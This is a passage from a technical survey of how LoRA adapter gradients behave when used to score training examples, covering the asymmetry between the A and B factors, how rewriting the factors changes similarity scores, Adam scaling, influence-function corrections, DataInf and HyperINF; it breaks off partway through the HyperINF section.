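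A first changes at the second step. B is proportional to η at that point, so the change in A is proportional to η² and its effect on BA is proportional to η³. Malekmohammadi and colleagues give the same order for the difference between ordinary LoRA and LoRA with A frozen. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *HRP*, that the difference grows at most with the square of the training time when the training steps are very small. Nearly all of the learning early in training therefore takes place in B.

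Chen and colleagues also show that if A₀ misses a direction, training may not correct it. They study an adapter that learns to approximate a fixed target matrix. If A₀ gives zero weight to one of the target's principal input directions, the adapter never learns that component, even though training can change A. An example whose gradient consisted only of that component would have an adapter gradient of zero throughout training. A random A₀ almost never gives a direction a weight of exactly zero, but small weights are common.

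### The toy case after B has grown

In the two-weight example, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the correct cosine is 0. Let s = 1 and A = (1, 1), and let B be a single number b. The gradient for B is 1 for both examples, while the gradient for A is (b, 0) for the first and (0, b) for the second. The cosine between the combined gradients is 1/(1 + b²), which falls from 1 at b = 0 toward the correct value of 0 as b grows.

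| b | Adapter gradient, first example | Adapter gradient, second example | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | 0.1 |

As b grows, the cosine approaches the correct value of 0. The dot product stays at 1 for every b, and the cosine falls only because the gradients get longer.

Recovery is complete here because the layer has one output, so B is a single number, b, and the gradient for A is b times the full gradient. With two outputs, a rank-1 B is a column of two numbers. If that column is (b, 0), the gradient for A contains no information about the second output. When both examples have the output derivative (0, 1), their gradients for A are zero and the cosine stays at 1 however large b becomes.

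A larger B can also introduce an error. Suppose two examples have the same input, (1, 0), and output derivatives of (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Their full gradients are perpendicular, and so are their gradients for B. But their gradients for A depend only on the first output, where their derivatives are equal. The cosine between their combined gradients for A and B is b²/(2 + b²), which is 0 at b = 0, 0.33 at b = 1 and 0.82 at b = 3. In a layer with 4,096 outputs and a rank-8 adapter, the gradient for A leaves out at least 4,088 output directions, so both kinds of error can occur.

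### Which gradient counts for more

The scale s multiplies both gradients, so changing it while A and B stay the same doesn't affect the gradients' relative weight. But s and the learning rate η also control how fast B grows. With plain gradient descent, B is proportional to ηs after the first step, so doubling either η or s doubles the length of the gradients for A relative to those for B, and quadruples their relative weight in a dot product. With Adam, the first step changes each entry of B by about η regardless of the size of its gradient, so s has little effect at that stage.

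With the default initialization and 4,096 inputs, the entries of A have a standard deviation of about 0.009. After one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.0003, the entries of B have a magnitude of about 0.0003. For an example unrelated to the first batch, in a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the gradient for A then makes up about 0.1% of the squared length of the adapter gradient. If every later step moved each entry of B in the same direction, after 30 steps the entries of B would be as large as those of A.

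In practice, B grows quickly but stays smaller than A. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) tracked the norms of both matrices (the square root of the sum of squared entries). B's norm rose rapidly from near zero. A's norm was larger and held steady, never falling below its initial value. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) reports that in fine-tuned BART, T5 and Mistral-7B models, the sum of the A matrices' norms was 2.0 to 2.7 times the sum for the B matrices.

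Chen and colleagues' equations for training in very small steps help explain this. If both matrices have the same learning rate, the squared norm of A minus the squared norm of B never changes, so B's norm can't overtake A's. The toy case with A = (1, 1) and b = 3 would break this rule, although Adam does not follow the rule exactly. At the norm ratios measured in real models, the toy cosine would be between 0.67 and 0.78, still far from 0.

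These norms suggest that the gradient for B is usually larger than the gradient for A. In a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the gradient for A would make up 12 to 20% of their combined squared length for an example unrelated to B. But all of B's weight lies in at most r output directions. Suppose the rank is 8, the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and B spreads its weight evenly over eight directions. If an example's output derivative lies entirely within those directions, its gradient for A has 70 to 128 times the squared length of its gradient for B. The two gradients are equal in length when only about 1% of the derivative's squared length lies in those directions.

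So at a single checkpoint, the balance between A's and B's gradients can vary by example. Examples that push the layer's output in directions already used in training may appear mainly in A's gradient, which keeps their inputs whole. Those that push it in new directions appear mainly in B's gradient, where the random matrix A has compressed their inputs.

### What stays the same across training runs

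In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large repeatedly and compared the resulting A and B matrices. They measured similarity by the overlap between the subspaces that two matrices span. When they trained five times on one task with different initial values, the B matrices were similar but the A matrices were not. When they trained on four different tasks from the same initial values, the reverse was true. The final A therefore mostly reflects its initial values, while the final B mostly reflects the task.

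B is similar across random draws of A₀, even though it consists of gradients multiplied by A₀. This would happen if the summed gradients had only a few strong output directions, because nearly any random A₀ preserves those. If they had many equally strong directions, different draws would keep different mixtures of them.

Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, confirmed the result for A on a larger model, LLaMA2-7B. They trained rank-8 adapters on classification and summarization, and the A matrices were similar only if they started from the same random seed. Some earlier researchers had interpreted this similarity as knowledge shared between tasks. In both LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, B changed direction a lot during training and A changed very little.

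Ban and Ji's B matrices were fairly similar even across tasks, unlike those of Zhu and colleagues. This may be because both of Ban and Ji's tasks came from the same instruction dataset and used the same prompt template.

They also measured gradient sizes in LLaMA3-8B. The gradient for A was close to zero when three B matrices shared one A, but the gradient for B was much larger when three A matrices shared one B. If these gradients were computed over whole batches, individual examples could still have had substantial gradients for A that cancelled each other out.

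Part of the asymmetry comes from starting B at zero. When Zhu and colleagues instead started A at zero and B at random, the pattern reversed, and the similarity of the B matrices depended on their initial values. But some asymmetry remained, because A matrices trained from zero on the same task were, on average, less similar to one another than the B matrices had been in the standard arrangement.

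With random orthonormal starting values (perpendicular directions of equal length), the two arrangements trained almost equally well. Across seven language tasks, the standard one averaged 87.7 and the reverse 87.6. When B started from the Kaiming rule used for A, the average fell to 69.3, probably because the rule sets the size of the entries by the number of inputs. B has only r inputs, so its entries came out much larger.

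Zhu and colleagues found a clearer difference when they froze one matrix at random values and trained only the other. At rank 8, training only B averaged 87.4, and training only A averaged 85.1. They explain that a frozen A limits what the adapter can use from the input, while a frozen B confines its output to r random directions. Inputs often contain redundant information, so limiting the input does less harm than limiting the output.

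The success of training with A frozen does not extend to similarity scores. For linear regression with A frozen, Zhu and colleagues show that the best B contains the factor (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the inputs occupy only r dimensions, this factor undoes the uneven weighting that a random A causes. A plain dot product between gradients does not include this correction.

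A random A also does badly when inputs are not redundant. In the matrix-approximation problem of Chen and colleagues, every input direction counts equally. By their formula, the final loss with a frozen random A of rank 8 and 4,096 inputs averages 99.8% of the starting loss.

### Unequal learning rates

Hayou, Ghosh and Yu's training method, LoRA+, gives B a higher learning rate than A. Liao and Yu (2026) explain in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* that the argument for LoRA+ concerns very wide networks. If A and B have equal learning rates, their updates can't both have a lasting effect on the layer's output while keeping it stable. They can if B's learning rate is about n times A's, where n is the width of the network.

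Liao and Yu split the adapter's output after some training into what they call initialization noise, which is the learned B acting on A₀x, and signal, which is the learned B acting on the change in A. The noise is proportional to B's learning rate, and the signal is proportional to the product of both learning rates, so raising B's rate amplifies both. In Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B with standard initialization, they found that the noise was larger. They recommend dividing the variance of A's initial entries by a further factor of n, which made the signal dominate.

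"Noise" is a debatable name for the first part. Malekmohammadi and colleagues treat this part as full fine-tuning with randomly perturbed gradients, and Zhu and colleagues' experiments with a frozen A show that it can account for nearly all of the useful learning. It is random in the sense that the randomly initialized A₀ determines which input directions it can respond to.

Both proposals are meant to improve training, but they would also change similarity scores. Early in training with Adam, a learning rate 16 times higher for B makes B about 16 times larger. The gradients for A then become about 16 times longer, so their dot products count about 256 times as much relative to those for B. Liao and Yu's initialization makes the entries of A 64 times smaller at a width of 4,096, which divides the dot products of the gradients for B by 4,096. Two models trained on the same data to similar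 quality could therefore give different similarity scores because of these settings alone. Rewriting a finished adapter in an equivalent form, with a larger B and a smaller A, has a similar effect on plain dot products.

### Gradient masks at B = 0

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, encountered the zero gradient in a different setting. A model that learns several tasks in sequence tends to lose earlier skills. One way to limit this is to train only some of the adapter's entries, selected by a mask. A common method selects the entries with the largest gradients on sample data. Sun and colleagues asked whether this works better than choosing entries at random.

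If the method computes the gradients before training, every entry of A scores zero, so a gradient mask contains only entries of B. An ordinary random mask contains entries of both. Comparing the two masks therefore mixes the question of whether gradients are a good way to choose entries with the question of whether it is better to train B alone. Sun and colleagues avoided this by drawing both masks from B, each with 1,651,508 entries, or 10% of B's entries.

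They trained Qwen2.5-3B with rank-16 adapters on code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing, in that order, using 500 examples per task. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on the first four tasks, from the end of training on each task to the end of the sequence. Over seven random seeds, forgetting averaged 0.294 with the random mask and 0.449 with the gradient mask. The random mask did better in every seed, and also in all four seeds with a second model, Phi-2.

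About 80% of the difference in Qwen came from the medical task. The gradient mask also gave a better fit to each task at first, so part of the difference may be a trade-off between learning and retention. Accuracy on the two multiple-choice tasks did not differ reliably.

This study scores parameters by how much they should matter in later training, while data attribution scores examples. The study's result on forgetting therefore doesn't show that adapter gradients rank examples badly. The zero gradient for A also applies to data attribution, though. A has about 45% of this adapter's 29.9 million parameters, so about 45% of each example's complete adapter gradient would be zeros before training.

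*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) also selects entries of B before training. The gradient for one entry of B is one output derivative multiplied by one number from Ax, so a different draw of A can change which entries score highest. To avoid this, the paper selects whole rows of B, each of which corresponds to one output.

### Why attribution pipelines warm the adapter up

Most methods that score examples with adapter gradients first train the adapter briefly. Xia and colleagues report that selection works worse without this step. *GradientSpace* (2025), a clustering method, trains on a random 5% of the data for a few epochs to obtain "meaningful gradients". *Beyond Similarity* (2025), a data-selection method, trains on 5,000 random examples for four epochs.

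One reason for warm-up is that scores like TracIn's need checkpoints from a training run. In data selection, that run hasn't happened yet because the analyst is still choosing its data. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) gets around this by training briefly on a random subset.

Methods that imitate Adam's updates also need its running averages of past gradients, which don't exist before training. *Beyond Similarity* uses warm-up to obtain both these averages and the adapter's parameters.

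These averages also affect the balance between A and B, because Adam takes larger steps, relative to the gradient, for parameters whose gradients have been small. Suppose the entries of A's gradient are typically ten times smaller than those of B's. In a plain dot product, each entry of A contributes about a hundredth as much as an entry of B. Dividing each product by the typical gradient size for that entry, as Adam's scaling roughly does, raises the contribution to about a tenth. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026), a method that selects data during training, applies this kind of scaling before comparing examples, except at the first step, when Adam has no history.

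Warm-up also makes B nonzero, so the gradient for A can contribute to the scores. But A hardly moves, so the gradient for B still passes through nearly the same random matrix. The gradient for A now depends on which examples were in the warm-up sample. If a rare behaviour has output directions that did not occur in that sample, B will have little weight along them. Examples of that behaviour then affect the scores mainly through B's gradient, which depends on the random matrix A. Changing the warm-up sample can also change the scores, even when the random initialization stays the same.

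The choice of checkpoint matters for the same reason. *TAGCOS* (2024), which clusters gradients to choose training data, uses gradients from before training has converged because they are much larger then. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* gives early checkpoints more weight. B is smaller at early checkpoints, so both choices tend to favour the gradient for B, which reflects the random compression of the inputs.

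Some evidence suggests that warm-up gives an adapter better directions. *SDS-LoRA* (2026) takes an adapter's input and output directions from a short warm-up. Replacing them with random directions made the trained model worse, regardless of the warm-up's length. The paper attributes this to random directions matching the full fine-tuning gradient poorly. A longer warm-up slightly reduced performance. The experiment measured the trained model's performance, and similarity scores may not improve by the same amount.

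### Starting with a nonzero B

With a nonzero B, the gradient for A is available from the start. What it contains depends on where B comes from.

One option is to draw both matrices at random. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), this speeds up training by avoiding the small early gradients of standard LoRA. But BA then no longer starts at zero, so the pretrained weights need an adjustment, and storing the adapter alone is not enough to reproduce the model. An analyst who only wants gradients can ignore this drawback, because subtracting sBA from W0 before scoring leaves the model's function unchanged.

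Using a random B instead of B = 0 would spread the scoring error across more kinds of example pairs. In one layer at rank 8, two single-token gradients of length 1 with the same output derivative and perpendicular inputs should have a dot product of 0, but with B = 0 it has a standard deviation of 0.35. With a random B, the gradient for A would give exactly 0 for this pair because it does not compress the inputs, so weighting both gradients equally would halve the standard deviation to 0.18. But two examples with the same input and perpendicular output derivatives, which B's gradient alone scores correctly, would then also have an error of 0.18.

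Another option is to initialize both matrices from the pretrained weights. PiSSA, which Sun and colleagues mention as an exception to the zero-gradient problem, uses the principal singular vectors of W0, the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. The same model always gives the same starting A and B, so no random draw affects the scores. But the adapter still covers only r input and r output directions, and the main directions of W0 may not be the ones that distinguish training examples.

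Starting A at zero and B at random would swap their roles. At first, every score would come from the gradient for A, which keeps the input intact but reduces the output derivative to r random projections. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) concludes from an analysis of wide networks that this initialization does not allow stable and efficient learning with Adam, while the standard one does. This limitation matters less for a probe that computes gradients before any training.

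### Scoring with A or B alone

No published study appears to score training examples with the gradients of A alone or of B alone. Scores computed at B = 0 effectively use only the gradient of B, but comparing them with later scores doesn't isolate the role of A, because the model has changed too. Yu and colleagues combine the gradients of A and B across all 248 adapted weight matrices, at either the final adapter or eight checkpoints. Other methods randomly project the combined gradient, after which the contributions of A and B can't be separated.

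The experiment would take little compute because one backward pass produces both gradients as separate matrices. An analyst could score the same examples with each gradient at several checkpoints and compare the results with full-gradient scores. If the account above is right, redrawing A should mainly change the scores from B's gradient, and redrawing the warm-up sample should mainly change the scores from A's gradient.

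## Which scoring rules change when the same adapter is written differently?

An adapter affects the model only through the product BA, and many pairs of matrices B and A have the same product. Dot products and cosines between adapter gradients depend on which pair is used, so two analysts with identical models can get different similarity scores. Scaling the gradients as Adam does removes part of this dependence. An exact curvature correction removes all of it, but the damping and approximations that large models require reintroduce some.

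### Same product, different gradients

Let M be any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, and replace B by BM and A by M⁻¹A. The product is BMM⁻¹A = BA, so the model's outputs stay the same. Putting the new matrices into the gradient formulas sGAᵀ and sBᵀG gives

new gradient for B = (old gradient for B)(M⁻¹)ᵀ

new gradient for A = Mᵀ(old gradient for A)

In the simplest rewriting, M is c times the identity matrix. This multiplies B and the gradient for A by c, and divides A and the gradient for B by c.

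In the two-weight example with s = 1, A = (1, 1) and b = 1, the cosine between the adapter gradients is 0.5. Multiplying b by 3 and dividing A by 3 leaves the product at (1, 1), but the gradients become (1/3, 3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 3). Their dot product falls from 1 to 1/9, and their cosine to 1/82, or about 0.012. Using b = 1/3 and A = (3, 3) instead gives the same product but raises the cosine to 0.988. The full gradients are perpendicular in all three cases.

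For a general M, the dot product of two adapter gradients is

s² [ trace(G_i Aᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹A G_jᵀ) + trace(G_iᵀ BMMᵀBᵀ G_j) ]

M appears only as MMᵀ. If M is a rotation, MMᵀ is the identity, and all dot products and cosines stay the same. At rank 8, MMᵀ has 36 independent entries, so for each adapted weight matrix the similarity scores depend on 36 numbers that don't affect the model's behaviour.

Such rewritings can happen by accident. If an engineer folds a scale of s = 2 into B, the gradient for A stays the same and the gradient for B halves. Compressing a trained adapter and splitting the result into two new factors also changes the balance between the two gradients.

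If the adapter is only a probe, a score should not depend on how the adapter is factored, because nothing about the model under study favours one pair of factors over another. If the model was trained through the adapter, the score should depend on the factors because they change the effect of a training step. In the two-weight example, a gradient step of size η on the first example changes the output for the second by −η when A = (1, 1) and by −η/9 when A = (1/3, 1/3), to first order. One-step scores should therefore use the factors from the training run.

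### Kim's audit of component rankings

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how much rewriting a model affects decisions based on its gradients. Kim rewrote a trained model, checked that its predictions stayed the same, ranked the parts of each version by the length of their gradients, and compared the two rankings. In an adapter, each part is a rank component, made up of one column of B and the matching row of A.

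Kim proved that rewriting can produce any ranking of such components. Suppose a component's gradients have squared lengths p on the A side and q on the B side, both above zero. After rescaling by c, its squared score is

c²p + q/c²

The squared score has a minimum of 2√(pq) but no maximum. Each component can have its own c, so rescaling can give the components any scores above their minima and therefore rank them in any order. For example, at c = 1, a component with p = q = 1 has a squared score of 2 and ranks below one with p = q = 4, which has a squared score of 8. Rescaling the first by c = 3 raises its squared score to 9.1 and reverses the order without changing the model's outputs.

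The experiments included six trained LoRA adapters. Three were rank-16 adapters for DistilBERT on movie-review sentiment, with 384 rank components each, and three were rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa on paraphrase detection, with 288 each. Kim compared the twelve highest-scoring components before and after rescaling the components. The rescaling changed no predictions, but the median overlap between the two sets of twelve was five components for DistilBERT (0.417) and four for RoBERTa (0.333).

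When Kim removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the components from these adapters, the sets removed from the two versions were quite different, but the median difference in accuracy was only 0.34 percentage points for DistilBERT and zero for RoBERTa. Removing attention heads produced a much larger difference in one ELECTRA model, where four of the 22 heads removed differed between the two versions, and accuracy afterwards was 50.92% for one and 94.84% for the other.

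That ELECTRA test used scale factors from 0.125 to 10, but Kim found that public models needed factors of only 0.84 to 1.08 to make their paired attention matrices equal in size. Adapters tend to be less balanced. In the fine-tuned models where A's norms summed to 2.0 to 2.7 times B's, balancing would take a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, which is within the range of 0.5 to 2 that Kim calls mild. In DistilBERT's attention layers, mild rescaling left an average overlap of 0.787 between the top three heads.

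### Why examples are harder to reorder than components

Kim's theorem does not apply to rankings of training examples, because each component can have its own scale, but rewriting the adapter applies to all examples at once.

Consider one adapted weight matrix and a rescaling by c. Let d_B be the dot product of the query's and a candidate's gradients for B, and let d_A be the same for A. The candidate's score is

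d_B/c² + c²d_A

Suppose one candidate has d_B = 3 and d_A = 1, and another has d_B = 1 and d_A = 2. With c = 1, the first scores higher, 4 to 3. With c² = 2, d_B is halved and d_A is doubled, so the second scores higher, 4.5 to 3.5. The order can change because the first candidate is closer to the query on the B gradient and the second is closer on the A gradient. A candidate that leads on both terms stays ahead under any rescaling.

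As the scale factor c increases, any two candidates can swap order at most once. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so varying c alone can produce at most 46 of their 3,628,800 possible rankings. Using a general M for each of a hundred or more weight matrices allows many more rankings, but some orders remain fixed. For example, if one candidate's gradient is twice another's, its score is always twice as large.

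In Kim's 216 tests on DistilBERT's attention layers, the ranking of individual examples by gradient length hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.9978 even for the widest range of scales. Private training, however, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, and rewriting the LoRA adapters changed whether this happened for a median of 8.33% of examples in DistilBERT and 14.58% in RoBERTa. The ranking can stay stable while these decisions change because rescaling can lengthen most gradients by a similar factor, which moves some across the threshold.

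These results give only limited reassurance about similarity rankings. Gradient length measures an example's similarity to itself, and high-loss examples tend to have long gradients for both A and B. Cosine similarity ignores length and depends only on the angle between two examples' gradients, which Kim did not measure.

For one weight matrix, the cosine approaches that of the A gradients alone as c grows, and that of the B gradients alone as c shrinks. Rewriting the adapter therefore has little effect when these two cosines are similar and the A gradient makes up a similar share of the total gradient length in both examples. An analyst can check this without retraining by rewriting a saved adapter with values of c such as 0.5 and 2 and counting how many of the top-ranked examples change.

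### Balanced factors and an invariant score

Kim's simplest remedy is to balance the factors before computing gradients. For one pair of matrices, this means choosing

c = √(‖A‖/‖B‖)

and replacing B by cB and A by A/c, which gives them equal norms. All versions that differ only by a scale factor lead to the same balanced pair. In the LoRA experiments, Kim balanced each column of B against its row of A, which restored an overlap of 1.000 in all six adapters.

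In the two-weight example, balancing gives a cosine of 1/3 whichever version we start from, but this is a wrong estimate of the full-gradient cosine, which is 0. Kim makes a similar point about pruning, where balanced versions give the same heads to remove, but removing them can still harm accuracy.

Balancing single columns also fails if M mixes them. For dot products and cosines, a stricter balancing condition, BᵀB = AAᵀ, fixes this when A and B both have full rank (they use all r dimensions). The balanced factors can differ only by a rotation, which doesn't change either score. At the start of training, when B = 0, no balanced version exists.

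The other remedy is a score that is the same for every invertible M. With D_A and D_B as the gradients for A and B, and s set to 1, its square is

trace(P⁻¹D_A D_Aᵀ) + trace(Q⁻¹D_BᵀD_B) − trace(Q⁻¹ΨᵀP⁻¹Ψ)

where P = BᵀB, Q = AAᵀ and Ψ = D_A Aᵀ. Kim proves that this is the squared length of the full gradient after removing (I − UUᵀ)G(I − VVᵀ), the part that the adapter loses. U and V depend only on the product BA, so the score does too. The first two terms measure what the gradients for A and B retain without the stretching, and the third subtracts what both contain.

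Kim uses this score to measure whole matrices, but the same algebra gives a similarity score for examples. In each term, one copy of the gradients comes from example i and the other from example j:

trace(P⁻¹D_A,i D_A,jᵀ) + trace(Q⁻¹D_B,iᵀD_B,j) − trace(Q⁻¹Ψ_iᵀP⁻¹Ψ_j)

In the two-weight example, the three terms are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so the similarity is 0 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for every nonzero b, which matches the full-gradient value. In a larger layer, this score would still leave out the part of the gradient that the adapter loses. It would also give full weight to every direction that B covers, even if B is very small along that direction or learned it from only a few warm-up examples.

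### Adam-scaled gradients

Adam divides each entry's step by √v, where v is a running average of that entry's squared gradients. If rewriting the adapter makes an entry's gradients c times larger, √v also becomes c times larger, so dividing a gradient by √v cancels the change. A method that compares two gradients cancels the change completely only if it scales both of them this way.

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* divides each product of two gradient entries by √v once. Rescaling the entries by c multiplies the product by c² and √v by c, so each term still changes by a factor of c instead of c². If v is computed from the two examples in the toy case, the cosine is 0.41 for b = 1 and 0.07 for b = 3, compared with 0.5 and 0.012 without the division.

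Xia and colleagues' approach scales only the training gradient, so it has the same effect on the dot product. Dividing both gradients by √v would cancel a rescaling completely. The cosine in the toy example would then be 1/3 for every nonzero b, as it is with balanced factors.

Mixing columns can also change Adam-scaled scores, because v has a separate value for each entry. Suppose a small part of two gradients is (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The typical sizes of the two entries are 1 and 0.1, and dividing each product in the cosine by the typical size of its entry gives 0.82. After a 45-degree rotation, both entries have a typical size of 0.71 and the Adam-scaled cosine is 0.98. The plain cosine is 0.98 before and after the rotation. Adam scaling therefore makes the scores less sensitive to stretching but, unlike plain gradients, sensitive to rotation.

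Kim also checked whether the problem came from carrying over Adam's history incorrectly. Using a pair of attention matrices in RoBERTa, Kim collected Adam's running averages over 512 examples in both the original and rescaled versions. The averages matched after conversion, but the resulting updates to the product of the two matrices had a cosine similarity of only 0.676, and one was 3.5 times as long as the other. After balancing, the cosine similarity with the original update was 0.995.

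Adam scaling can still be useful for choosing data. When *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* used plain dot products instead of Adam-scaled ones to select half of each training batch for Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on four tasks fell by 0.82 points. The error of the selected update rose from 0.61 to 0.74 of the full batch's error, although this comparison favours Adam because the errors were measured with Adam's scaling. The top eight layers accounted for two thirds of the total squared length of the plain gradients, while Adam scaling spread it evenly over the layers. Its benefit here may therefore come more from balancing the layers than from balancing A and B.

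### Exact curvature correction

An influence function multiplies one gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix H before taking the dot product. To see what rewriting does, put all the entries of an adapter gradient into one vector g. Rewriting replaces g by Rg, where R is an invertible matrix that depends on M, and replaces H by RHRᵀ. The corrected score is then

(Rg_i)ᵀ (RHRᵀ)⁻¹ (Rg_j) = g_iᵀ H⁻¹ g_j

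The two changes cancel, for rotations and for stretching alike.

For an adapter, H never has an ordinary inverse at a minimum, because rewriting the adapter can move A and B in r² independent directions without changing their product. At rank 8, that is 64 directions for each adapted matrix if A and B have full rank. The loss is flat along these directions and every example's gradient is perpendicular to them, so one can use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts H only in the directions where it is not zero. The cancellation still holds if both gradients lie within those directions.

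In the two-weight example, let H be the sum of ggᵀ over the two training examples. Their cross-influence, meaning the corrected score between them, is then 0 for every nonzero b, and the full gradients also give 0. But this match is weak evidence, because any two independent gradients have a cross-influence of 0 when H is the sum over just those two examples.

Adding a third example with input (1, 1) gives a better test. The full gradients are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the cross-influence of the first two is −1/3. The adapter gradients also give −1/3 for every nonzero b, even though the dot product of the first two is positive. Curvature correction removes both the distortion from A and the effect of rewriting the adapter. It can do this here because the adapter's two gradients together retain the full gradient. In a layer with many inputs and outputs, the corrected score would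 still be the same for all versions of the adapter, but it could differ from the full-gradient score.

At b = 0, the correction fails even in the two-example case. Both adapter gradients are (1, 0, 0), so H has a single nonzero entry of 2, and the examples' influence on each other is 1/2. Each example's influence on itself is also 1/2, so the two remain indistinguishable. The correction can reweight directions present in the adapter gradients, but it can't recover a difference between inputs that the gradients no longer contain.

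### Damping and separate blocks

An undamped correction has little practical use for large models. If an adapter has millions of parameters and the dataset has ten thousand examples, the gradients are usually linearly independent. When H is built from such gradients, the cross-influence between any two different training examples is 0. Influence methods therefore add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

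This makes the score depend on how the adapter is written again, because λ stays the same while the curvature changes. Kim shows this for a simpler correction that handles each entry separately, where rescaling by c is equivalent to keeping the original gradients and replacing λ with c²λ. For the full matrix, rewriting the adapter is equivalent to using a different amount of damping in each direction.

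In the toy case with two examples and λ = 0.1, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | b = 1/3, A = (3, 3) | b = 1, A = (1, 1) | b = 3, A = (1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Cosine | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Adam-scaled cosine, one division by √v | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Influence, no damping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence, λ = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

Damping matters most when b is small. The two examples differ only in their gradients for A, where the curvature is b². At b = 1/3, the curvature is 0.11, about the same as λ, so the correction recovers only about half of the difference. If λ is much larger than all the curvature, the score becomes the plain dot product divided by λ.

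Most methods also divide H into blocks, usually one per layer, and ignore the terms between them. Without damping, the scores still do not change when the adapter is rewritten, because M acts within a single layer. This holds even with separate blocks for A and B, because M never mixes the entries of A with those of B.

But treating A and B as separate blocks can bring back the error from the random A. In the toy case, the B block contributes 1/2 and the A block contributes 0, so the cross-influence is 1/2 for every b. If the two entries of A had opposite signs, it would be −1/2. The exact correction gives 0 because it includes the terms between A and B, which this approximation leaves out.

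### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, developed an influence method for models trained with LoRA. They begin with the damped correction for one layer, with H replaced by the average of g_i g_iᵀ over the n training examples. For a loss based on the probability of the correct answer, this average equals the Hessian in expectation if the answers are drawn from the model's own predictions. For a query gradient v and a candidate's gradient g_k, the score to compute is

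−vᵀ [ average of (g_i g_iᵀ) + λI ]⁻¹ g_k

A negative value means giving the candidate more weight should lower the query's loss. Computing this value for a layer with d adapter parameters requires inverting a d by d matrix.

The main step in DataInf is to swap the inverse and the average:

[ average of (g_i g_iᵀ + λI) ]⁻¹ ≈ average of [ (g_i g_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ]

Each matrix on the right involves only one example, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse directly:

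(g_i g_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [ I − g_i g_iᵀ / (λ + ‖g_i‖²) ]

Putting this into the score gives, for each layer,

(1/λ) [ average over i of (v · g_i)(g_i · g_k) / (λ + ‖g_i‖²) − v · g_k ]

The last term is the plain dot product. The average subtracts the part of that product that lies along directions common in the training data. The final score is the sum over layers. The method doesn't need to build or store a d by d matrix.

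The formula is built from dot products of adapter gradients, so its scores depend on how the adapter is written unless something cancels the change. Kwon and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry in the block. Rescaling by c leaves the scores unchanged if A and B are separate blocks, because λ scales with the squared gradients, but it generally changes them if A and B share a block. Stretching some columns more than others can change the scores in either case.

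Averaging the separate inverses gives the same result as inverting the average only in special cases. With a single parameter, gradients of 1 and 3, and λ = 1, the correct inverse is 1/6, or about 0.17, while the average of the separate inverses is 0.30. Kwon and colleagues prove that when the gradient entries and λ are bounded, the error in the inverse grows at most in proportion to d². They conclude that the method suits LoRA because each layer has few trainable parameters.

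The paper acknowledges that its bound may be pessimistic, and for a fixed λ it is. All eigenvalues of both matrices lie between 0 and 1/λ, so the matrix error can't exceed 1/λ for any d. The error in the influence score can still grow with d because the matrix error is multiplied by the lengths of two gradients.

The formula suggests a more direct reason for preferring few parameters. Suppose all training gradients have the same length, and one shared direction accounts for half of each gradient's squared length. DataInf then roughly halves the weight of that direction compared with a direction absent from the data. For a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, d = 65,536, and the damping rule makes λ about 650,000 times smaller than the squared gradient length. The exact correction would then reduce the shared direction's weight by a factor of about 330,000. This factor grows with d,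 while DataInf's correction stays about the same.

Kwon and colleagues compared each method's scores with the exact damped scores for RoBERTa-large on four text-classification datasets with 20% of the labels flipped. They tested ranks 1, 2 and 4, with 20 runs for each setting. On the paraphrase dataset at rank 1, the correlation with the exact scores was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the plain dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA, an older method that approximates the inverse through repeated updates. DataInf was closest to the exact scores at all three ranks, but its agreement with them generally fell as the rank rose.

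Even at rank 1, a correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variance in the exact scores unexplained, and most adapters have a rank well above 4. The exact scores came from adapter gradients, so the experiment tests how well DataInf approximates the inverse, not how well the adapter substitutes for the full weights. Raising the rank can reduce one error while increasing the other, because it makes the random projection by A more accurate but gives DataInf a larger matrix to approximate.

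### HyperINF

*HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) keeps the inverse of the average but makes the matrix smaller. It leaves the gradient for A or B as a matrix g with d rows and r columns, where d is now the width of the layer. The usual curvature estimate first flattens this gradient into a vector with rd entries, so the matrix to invert has r²d² entries. *HyperINF* instead uses ggᵀ, which has d² entries, and applies its damped inverse to all r columns. At rank 16, this takes 0.39% of the memory, or 67 megabytes instead of 17 gigabytes when d = 4,096 and each entry takes four bytes.

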